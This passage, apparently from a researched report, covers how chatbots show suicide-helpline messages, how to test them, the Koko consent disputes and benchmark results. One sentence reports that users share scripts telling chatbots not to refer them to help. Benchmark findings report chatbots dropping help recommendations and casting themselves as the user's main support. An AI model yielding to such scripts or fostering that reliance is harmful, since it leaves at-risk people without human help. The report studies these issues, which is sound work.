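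Those trials used fixed menus and prewritten answers. A chatbot can let people explain in their own words and respond to what they say. That might work better, but it might also work worse, because it could dispute what someone says they experienced or make a false promise about a helpline, such as that it never contacts the police. No trial covered so far has tested barrier questions in an open conversation.

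The order matters more than the exact wording. A chatbot can show the number immediately so that willing people can go straight to the service, as Koko let them do. It can ask about barriers only if the person turns the number down or says a helpline didn't help before.

### Whether users can turn it off

A novelist who sees the banner while working on every chapter has a good reason to want to turn it off, and so does someone who already knows the number and finds the banner upsetting. Letting them turn it off respects their choice and might keep them from ignoring later messages.

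But people at high risk may also use the switch. According to Whiteside, suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot to act as a therapist and not to refer them to professionals or outside resources. Someone who turns off the banner while they feel well may also be in a crisis a month later. Common Sense Media found that Claude held firm when testers pushed back. This prevents users from talking the chatbot out of offering help, but it may feel like pressure to someone who has already said no.

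A permanent off switch could also be illegal in a product that California's or New York's referral requirement covers, because neither has an exception for users who opt out.

A temporary pause in the messages is easier to defend. Claude's banner already has a two-hour gap between displays, and Anthropic tells users that their accounts won't be penalized whether or not they use the resources. An operator could allow a longer pause for a writing project, as long as the message returns when the user makes a clear statement about their own life. It is uncertain whether a classifier can reliably tell such statements from fiction, because people sometimes describe their own thoughts through a character.

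### Three replies to the same person

Suppose someone in the United States writes late at night that they often wish they wouldn't wake up, and that calling a hotline last year didn't help. These are passive suicidal thoughts, meaning a wish to be dead without a stated intention to act on it.

The chatbot could give only the number:

> If you are thinking about suicide, help is available. Call or text 988 at any time.

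This reply is accurate and takes a few seconds to read. It could be what someone who has never heard of 988 needs, and the evidence that many callers feel better by the end of a call weakly supports it. But this person already knows about hotlines and has just said that one didn't help. The reply doesn't address that, much like a chatbot's reply to the Czech woman who felt let down by her local crisis line.

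It could give the number and continue the conversation:

> I'm sorry. That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you might not want to call again. Are you having any thoughts of killing yourself tonight? You can call or text 988 if you want to reach a person, and we can keep talking either way.

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, chatbot users preferred a reply that acknowledged what the person had said and then gave crisis resources. It is also important to ask directly whether the person has a plan, because they haven't said. Nobody has tested whether this reply makes people safer or more likely to contact a service than a crisis number alone.

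Or it could ask about the barrier:

> I'm sorry the call didn't help. What went wrong? If you tell me, we can look for something that suits you better. If you need someone right now, you can call or text 988.

The next reply would depend on the answer. If the person couldn't speak freely because their family was in the next room, the chatbot could suggest texting. If they felt the counsellor was rushing them, it could offer to help them write to a friend or start a safety plan. Koko's trial gives this approach some support. However, this user is more like the people in the ResourceBot study who had already called a crisis line and thought little of it, and the prompts didn't seem to persuade anyone in that study. It is also unknown whether an open question would work better than ResourceBot's menu.

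A sensible chatbot would probably start with the second reply, then ask what went wrong with last year's call once it knew more about the immediate danger. If the person said they planned to act tonight, that question could wait, and the chatbot should focus on connecting them to someone immediately.

### The case for keeping the plain insert

The longer replies may be better, but there is also a strong case for the plain insert. It costs the operator almost nothing and can save a life even if it almost never works. None of the studies covered so far shows that it causes serious harm.

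Based on the earlier rough estimate, which relies partly on invented rates, a banner would prevent one death for every 225,000 to 1.25 million displays. Showing 1.2 million banners a week would therefore prevent between one and five deaths a week. The true number could be zero, but an operator that removed the banner because hardly anyone clicks on it might be giving up a large benefit it couldn't observe.

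The plain insert is also predictable, because a clinician can check a fixed sentence once and everyone then sees the approved wording. A model's warm, personal replies to a suicidal person may contain mistakes that a phone number can't, and nobody can check every reply.

This case has two weaknesses. The lack of evidence for serious harm is only weakly reassuring, because no study has followed people who felt dismissed to see whether they later avoided help. The message also costs the operator little but adds to the work of helplines, where a counsellor has to answer each call. Google is giving crisis helplines $30 million over three years, according to Jones Bell and Richardson, and other companies that send people to helplines could reasonably help pay for them.

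Still, the case for showing a helpline number is good enough to keep it on the screen while better replies remain untested. That case doesn't justify repeating the number in every reply or ending the conversation, because a chatbot can show it without doing either.

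## Measure the real effect: outcomes, trial designs and sample sizes

Before testing a new reply or banner, an operator has to decide what would make it better than the old one. Clicks are easy to count, but clicking may not help the person who does it. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that even a very large trial could miss a real effect.

### What to count

The table ranks possible outcomes from the easiest to count to the most important.

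| Outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The message appears | A looser trigger increases displays even if nobody benefits |
| The person clicks | Some people dial by hand without clicking, and others click but never call |
| The person contacts a service | Some hang up or give up waiting |
| Someone answers | The rate depends on the helpline's staffing, and the conversation may not help |
| The person is less distressed hours or days later | Many people don't answer surveys, and those who do may be better off than the rest |
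| The person doesn't harm themselves | People may hide self-harm, and hospital records include only what someone treated |
| The person doesn't die | Deaths are so rare that chance can easily hide an effect or create a false one |

An improvement in one outcome doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next. In Van der Burgt's trial, stated willingness to contact the helpline rose but clicks didn't. People responded to 87% of ResourceBot's prompts but never reported a contact an hour later.

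For most operators, answered helpline contacts are probably the best main outcome. They are common enough to count within weeks, and few steps separate them from a benefit. But a person who calms down or phones a friend may not need a helpline, so operators should also ask a random sample of users the next day how they feel and whether they got help from anyone.

The rate should include everyone whose trigger fired, not only those who clicked. Otherwise a message could look better just because it put off the people least likely to call.

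### Count the harms too

A trial that counts only contacts would miss the harms described in the sections on habituation and alienation. An operator could look for at least four of those harms.

The operator can first compare how many people in each group end the conversation within a few minutes of the message. Logs won't show whether those people calmed down or gave up, so the operator has to ask them. Of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 16% went to sleep after talking to a chatbot, which the researchers see as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. But one of those people had gone to bed frustrated by repeated suggestions to call a helpline.

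People may also reword what they write to avoid the trigger. Counts based on the trigger would miss them, but a second classifier could check for the same meaning in other words without displaying anything. This means scanning more private conversations, so it needs a strong justification.

Some people may disclose less in later conversations. If one group triggers the message less often over the next month, its members may have recovered or may have stopped confiding in the chatbot. Researchers could ask them in a survey whether they have held anything back.

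Finally, people may dismiss later messages faster. To test this, the operator can show both groups the same message a month later and compare how they respond.

### Randomise users between two versions

The simplest trial randomly assigns each user one of two versions and keeps them on that version. Both groups get a helpline number, so nobody goes without one for the sake of the research.

In the Koko trial described by Jaroszewski and colleagues, the server created a random ID for each new user, turned it into a number, and assigned the user to a group by whether the number was odd or even. The groups had 19,612 and 19,838 users, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An operator should check the group sizes before looking at any results, because a lopsided split, like the one in the Australian ad study, can reveal a fault in the assignment.

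Koko assigned users to groups at sign-up because its existing tool for testing things like colour schemes worked that way. This was safe because both groups used the same app until the classifier first flagged them. After the first message, the people who see each later message may differ between the groups. For example, if one version leads people to reword their posts, fewer of them will be flagged a third time, and those who are may be unusual. The analysis should therefore follow everyone from the time they are first flagged.

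The comparison also assumes that people see only their own group's version. Someone who uses two accounts, or reads a friend's screenshot, may see both. This overlap usually makes the difference between the versions look smaller than it is.

### Hold back the message from some people

To measure a message's effect compared with no message, a randomised trial needs a group that doesn't see it. *Cobalt+*, a trial of mental health support for hospital staff, had such a group. *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* reports that researchers randomly assigned 642 staff to receive regular text messages with links to support and symptom questionnaires, and 633 to usual care. All had consented. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a trial with a similar comparison.

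Withholding a crisis message is harder to justify. Nobody knows how much good the message does, which is a reason to test it, but it costs almost nothing to show and could save a life. A holdout is easiest to defend where people don't get the message now. If an operator plans to add a helpline box in a new language, it could start with a random half of users and give the box to everyone a month later. It could also withhold repeat displays from people who have seen the message before. But it shouldn't withhold help from someone who has stated a plan to harm themselves. The referral laws in California and New York may also forbid a complete holdout in the chatbots they cover.

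In a chatbot, people in the holdout group may still get a referral from the model. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in the first reply of 99.7% of their test conversations. If the model keeps giving referrals, removing the banner tests only what the banner adds to them.

### Vary how often people see it

To test habituation, an operator could show the message to one group at every trigger and to another at most once a week. After a month, everyone would get the same message at their next trigger. If people in the first group were less likely to respond, repetition would be the likely cause.

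The Chrome experiment described earlier used a similar approach when it randomly varied how long the browser remembered a user's decision. None of the studies covered so far used this approach with a crisis message.

This test works only if the two groups are still similar after a month. If frequent messages drove away the users they annoyed most, the remaining users would be the most tolerant ones, and repetition would look harmless. The operator should also report how many people in each group reached the final test.

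### Launch in one country at a time

An operator that can't randomise individual users could launch the message in different countries at different times, in random order. It could then compare the change in helpline contacts in each country with the change in countries that don't have the message yet.

Suppose monthly helpline contacts rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in a country that gets the message, and from 1,000 to 1,120 in a similar country that doesn't. The estimated effect is 80 extra contacts, not 200, because contacts would probably have risen by 120 anyway. The Oregon media campaign study similarly compared calls in Oregon with calls in eight other states. This design needs only the helplines' monthly totals, so nobody has to share information about individual users.

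The estimate is wrong if the countries would have followed different trends without the message. A celebrity's suicide or a helpline advertising campaign in one country could make the trends differ. The Bing log study is the closest published comparison between countries with and without a helpline box. But Cheng and Yom-Tov had no data from before and after a launch, so they couldn't separate the box's effect from lasting differences between places.

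Comparing countries also takes more people than comparing individuals, because people in the same country share a helpline, news and holidays. In a simple comparison, the number needed grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each country and ρ measures how alike they are. With 10,000 people per country and a ρ of 0.001, the trial needs 11 times as many people. Adding millions of users in the same two countries wouldn't solve the problem.

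### Compare people just above and below the threshold

An operator can use a classifier's threshold to compare people who see the message with people who don't, without changing who gets it. Suppose the message appears at scores of 0.80 or higher. People who score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the second group sees it. The operator can plot contacts against the score and fit a line on each side of 0.80. A jump at the threshold would suggest that the message caused it.

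The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell published the first study of this kind, known as a regression discontinuity, in 1960. They compared students whose test scores were just above and just below the cut-off for a merit award.

The comparison fails if something else also changes at the threshold. A high score might send the conversation to a human reviewer or change the model's instructions, and the operator couldn't tell whether that or the message caused the jump. Users who know how to avoid the trigger could also keep their scores below the threshold. Koko's system used the classifier's result when its confidence was above 0.95 and otherwise left the decision to three moderators, so no single score separated the people who got the message from those who didn't.

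Even when it works, this method measures the effect only on borderline cases. An operator could get a stronger result for the same people by randomising everyone who scores between, say, 0.70 and 0.80. If the current threshold is 0.80, people in that range don't get the message now, so the trial wouldn't withhold it from anyone who would otherwise see it.

### Let helplines count arrivals without names

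A helpline can count how many people came from each version of a message if each version has its own link or phone number. One version might open a text conversation through link A and the other through link B, with the same counsellors answering both. The helpline would then send the operator the total for each link, without names.

Onie and colleagues did something close to this with their American search ads. Google's advertising system reported clicks and calls only as totals, so the researchers couldn't identify anyone. But Google, not the helpline, counted the calls, so the study couldn't show how many people got an answer. A tag at the helpline's end would provide that number.

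Tagged contacts don't include people who remember the number and dial it themselves. This has little effect on the comparison if it happens equally in both groups. But if one version prints a large phone number and the other has a large button, the button version will probably produce more tagged contacts even if total contacts are the same. The tagged route should therefore be equally easy to use in both versions. The tag should also identify only the version, and the helpline should combine days with very few contacts so that nobody can work out who called.

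### How many people a trial needs

Most planners use two standard settings. A significance level of 5% means that a message with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. A power of 80% means that if the message has the effect the planners assumed, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

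The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The rates expected in the two groups are p₁ and p₂. To detect a rise in contact from 4% to 5%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700

For deaths, suppose that 140 per 100,000 people shown the old message would die by suicide within a year, about ten times the rate in the whole American population. To detect a 10% fall, to 126 per 100,000:

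n = 7.85 × (0.001398 + 0.001258) ÷ 0.00014² ≈ 1.06 million

The table adds three other examples. All the starting rates are assumptions.

| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress the next day | One-tenth of a standard deviation | 1,600 | A university working with a small app |
| Contact | 4% to 5% | 6,700 | A national helpline or a mid-sized app |
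| Contact | 0.5% to 0.6% | 86,000 | A large search engine, social platform or chatbot |
| Self-harm within a year | 2% to 1.8% | 73,000 | Several large health systems together |
| Death within a year | 140 to 126 per 100,000 | 1.06 million | One of the largest platforms, with access to national death records |

(The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and the figure of 1,600 counts people who answer the survey.)

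The smaller contact trial could run on the Dutch helpline's website, where about 2,700 people a month score in the severe range on a self-test. Finding the 13,400 people needed for two groups would take at least five months, even if everyone took part. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, 172 of 650 users of a mental health chatbot set off at least one risk alert within 30 days. At that rate, a similar app would need about 12,000 users to find 3,200 people for the distress trial, and more to allow for unanswered surveys.

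Published trials have mostly been much smaller. The three studies of outreach messages that Spahn and colleagues reviewed had between 116 and 1,403 participants.

A trial needs more people if the message has a loose trigger, because many of those who see it are not at risk. Suppose the message raises the share of at-risk people who contact a crisis line from 4% to 5%, but only a fifth of those who see it are at risk and nobody else makes contact. The overall rate then rises from 0.8% to 1%, and the trial needs about 35,000 people per group instead of 6,700.

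Checking for harm may take more people than checking for benefit. If 20% of people normally leave soon after the message, detecting an increase to 21% takes about 26,000 people per group. A trial with 6,700 per group could easily miss that increase, so finding no significant difference would be only weak evidence that the message doesn't make more people leave.

The deaths trial optimistically assumes that a banner would reduce deaths by 10%, which is very unlikely. Earlier rough estimates suggested that a banner might prevent one death for every 225,000 to 1.25 million displays. At that rate, showing it once to each of 1.06 million people would prevent between one and five of the about 1,490 deaths expected in that group. Detecting even the larger effect would take about 1.1 billion people per group. No organisation can run a trial that large, so a single banner's effect on deaths can only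 be estimated by combining smaller steps.

### Koko's GPT-3 test

Platforms have enough users to run many of these trials, but less practice running them in a way that people in distress would accept. Koko's experience shows what can go wrong.

In October 2022, Koko let people on its peer-support service use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies to others who had asked for support. Helpers could edit, send or reject each draft. The test covered about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko didn't ask an ethics board to review the test.

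In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that people had rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved. He added that the approach had failed once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people who needed help.

Morris told Gizmodo that he had been misunderstood. He said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, and that Koko had explained the feature to users when they joined. Each message had a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports further clarifications, including that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge.

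Morris also said the test was exempt from informed consent, according to a New Scientist article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* gives his reasons: participants had opted in, they were anonymous, and a person checked each reply before sending it.

These precautions matter, but they don't settle the question. A note saying that AI helped write a message doesn't tell the reader they are part of an experiment. Anonymity protects people's privacy, but a bad reply can still harm them. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought it unclear whether users had known and consented. If they hadn't, he said in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the test was highly unethical. He wanted an independent committee to review such research. A review before the test could have established what users knew, which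 people later had to reconstruct from tweets.

The test was also weak as research. Helpers chose which drafts to send, so the higher ratings could partly reflect their choices. Koko took ethical risks without reliably learning whether the AI helped.

### Consent in a crisis

Cohen and colleagues describe a randomised trial that Koko also ran, a few months earlier. People sometimes confuse it with the GPT-3 test. For example, Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, cites the Cohen paper when discussing the GPT-3 test. A 2023 Motherboard article, available on downes.ca, covers the dispute over consent in the randomised trial.

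In the trial, researchers randomly gave 374 people aged 18 to 25 either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise for making a safety plan. Ten minutes later, people who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness. They were also more than twice as likely to report using the resources they had received. But ten minutes is a very short follow-up. The groups had also received different resources, so "using" them may not have meant the same thing in both groups.

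Participants had agreed only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, when the researchers believed those participants were at risk. Stony Brook University's ethics board decided that the university's staff weren't doing research on human subjects, because Koko ran the trial and the university only analysed data without names. The decision may satisfy the rules, but the participants had no more protection than if the university hadn't been involved. Caplan called the trial inexcusable.

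Morris argued that a consent form at that moment would drive many people away and block their access to help. This is a serious objection, but a trial can ask for consent without blocking access. In the Dutch trial, people who declined to take part went straight to the usual self-test.

Ethics committees can also waive consent when the risk is low and asking isn't practical. An Australian committee did so for the search ads study because the researchers couldn't ask people before they searched. An operator comparing two reasonable messages could request a similar waiver, tell users plainly when they join that it tests its safety messages, and let them opt out then. It should get separate consent before sending anyone a survey about suicide. Withholding a message needs a stronger justification and, where possible, individual consent.

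### Safety, dropout and who holds the data

Researchers need a plan for responding to participants who say they intend to kill themselves. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a panel of 24 experts, about 94% of whom agreed that the research team should directly contact a participant who gives a high-risk answer, within 12 to 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The panel made an exception for anonymous studies. In a separate review of 59 studies, only 58% monitored answers and intervened.

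Participants who know that an honest answer will bring a phone call may hide how they feel, which could distort the results, although the evidence on this is mixed. At a minimum, a survey should state whether anyone will read the answers in time to help, and offer crisis resources to everyone. An independent board should compare the groups on dates set in advance and have the power to stop the trial if one group is doing worse. Frequent unplanned checks would make the board more likely to stop the trial over a difference that arose by chance.

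Dropout can make a trial's results unreliable even when the trial enrolls enough people. Van der Burgt expected 10% of participants to drop out, but 36.8% did. The intention-to-treat analysis then replaced each missing yes-or-no answer with the most common of ten computer-generated guesses, so the results don't reflect how uncertain those guesses were. In Koko's barrier reduction trial, 58.7% of participants didn't answer the follow-up. Of these, 50.6% were at high risk, compared with 45.8% of those who answered, though chance could explain the difference.

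Inviting more people makes up for the missing answers but doesn't correct the bias. If 41% answer a survey, as in Koko's trial, an operator that needs 1,600 answers per group should invite about 3,900 people per group, but the 1,600 who answer may still differ from those who don't. This is another reason to use tagged contacts as the main outcome, since they don't require anyone to answer a question. The operator can also try harder to reach a small random sample of the people who didn't answer, and check whether they differ from those who did.

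No single organisation should hold all the data. The operator knows who saw which message, and the helpline knows who called and what they said. Combining their records would produce a list of suicidal people along with their private conversations. Instead, each could send totals to a university or another independent group, which would analyse them and have the right to publish the results.

Removing names isn't enough to justify sharing the conversations. Neville describes how Crisis Text Line gave anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created to build customer service software. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement after a public backlash in 2022. A careless study could cause the harm it was meant to measure, because people may avoid asking for help if they fear that a company will reuse what they write.

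### Why chatbot benchmarks can't answer the question

Many benchmarks send a chatbot a message about suicide and check whether its reply includes a hotline. This is quick and doesn't put anyone at risk. But no suicidal person reads the reply, so a benchmark can't show whether anyone called, felt dismissed or got better. More detailed tests such as DistressBench have the same limit.

A yes-or-no score for whether a chatbot gives a hotline also stops being informative once almost every chatbot passes. An early test, *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, found that Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT 3.5 all provided a hotline number, but only Bing gave 988. None addressed how lethal the situation might be.

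By September 2026, chatbots differed mainly in what they did after the first reply. Nepal and colleagues counted how many times a user could refuse help before a chatbot stopped recommending it. The averages ranged from 0.01 refusals for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 out of a possible 10 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of older and newer versions they tested, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

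A benchmark designer could reward persistence because it reminds users that human help is available, or penalise it because it may alienate them. Either choice would be a guess until a trial compares what happens to users. Nepal and colleagues call for experiments on whether people seek help.

Benchmarks may also test a different product from the one people use. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through their public websites and through the connections that software developers use. For the riskiest questions, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the developer connection and 4.6% on the websites. Across all questions, though, Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often on its website.

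Benchmarks run through developer connections, like Nepal and colleagues' test, could therefore misrepresent a company's own app. They may be more relevant to other companies' apps that use the same model with few added safeguards. A direct answer also isn't always bad. Cantor and colleagues counted a reply as direct if it recommended 988 to a user who asked for advice about suicidal thoughts.

A benchmark is still a useful check before release, because it can catch a model that forgets the helpline or gives the wrong number.

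### A study that a lab could run within months

A company with a widely used chatbot could start by testing one change to its existing banner, such as adding a sentence about what happens when a counsellor answers. Many people fear calling because they don't know what to expect. The risk would be low because users would get the same helpline with or without the change.

1. **Prepare.** The company gets an independent ethics review, publishes its plan, and agrees on two tagged text links with the helplines. It warns them about possible extra demand.
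2. **Randomise.** At a user's first trigger, the system assigns them to the old banner or the new one and keeps them in that group. The company enrols 86,000 people per group, spread over four weeks so that no single news story or weekend dominates.
3. **Count contacts.** The main outcome is the share of each group who start a conversation through the tagged link within 24 hours and get an answer. The helplines report only totals.
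4. **Ask about distress.** The next day, the company invites a random 3,900 people per group to take a short survey. It asks how they feel, whether they got help from anyone, whether the message felt dismissive, and whether they have held anything back since.
5. **Check for harm.** For 30 days, the company compares how often each group leaves early, triggers the banner again and dismisses it. An independent board reviews the results halfway through.
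6. **Publish.** The independent analysts publish the results whether or not the new banner does better.

If the rate of answered contacts rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, the old banner would lead to about 430 answered contacts and the new one to about 516. The helplines would handle 86 extra conversations in four weeks, which is manageable if those conversations are spread across several services.

ChatGPT has about 1.2 million users at risk each week, as estimated earlier, so a chatbot of that size could enrol enough people by including only a small share of those it flags. If the ethics review took a month, the whole study could take about four months.

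The company could also test repetition in the same trial. It would randomly assign half of each group to see the banner again at later triggers, while the other half keeps a small helpline button on the screen. Everyone would count in both comparisons, so the trial wouldn't need more people unless the company also wanted to know whether the new sentence works better with one schedule than the other.
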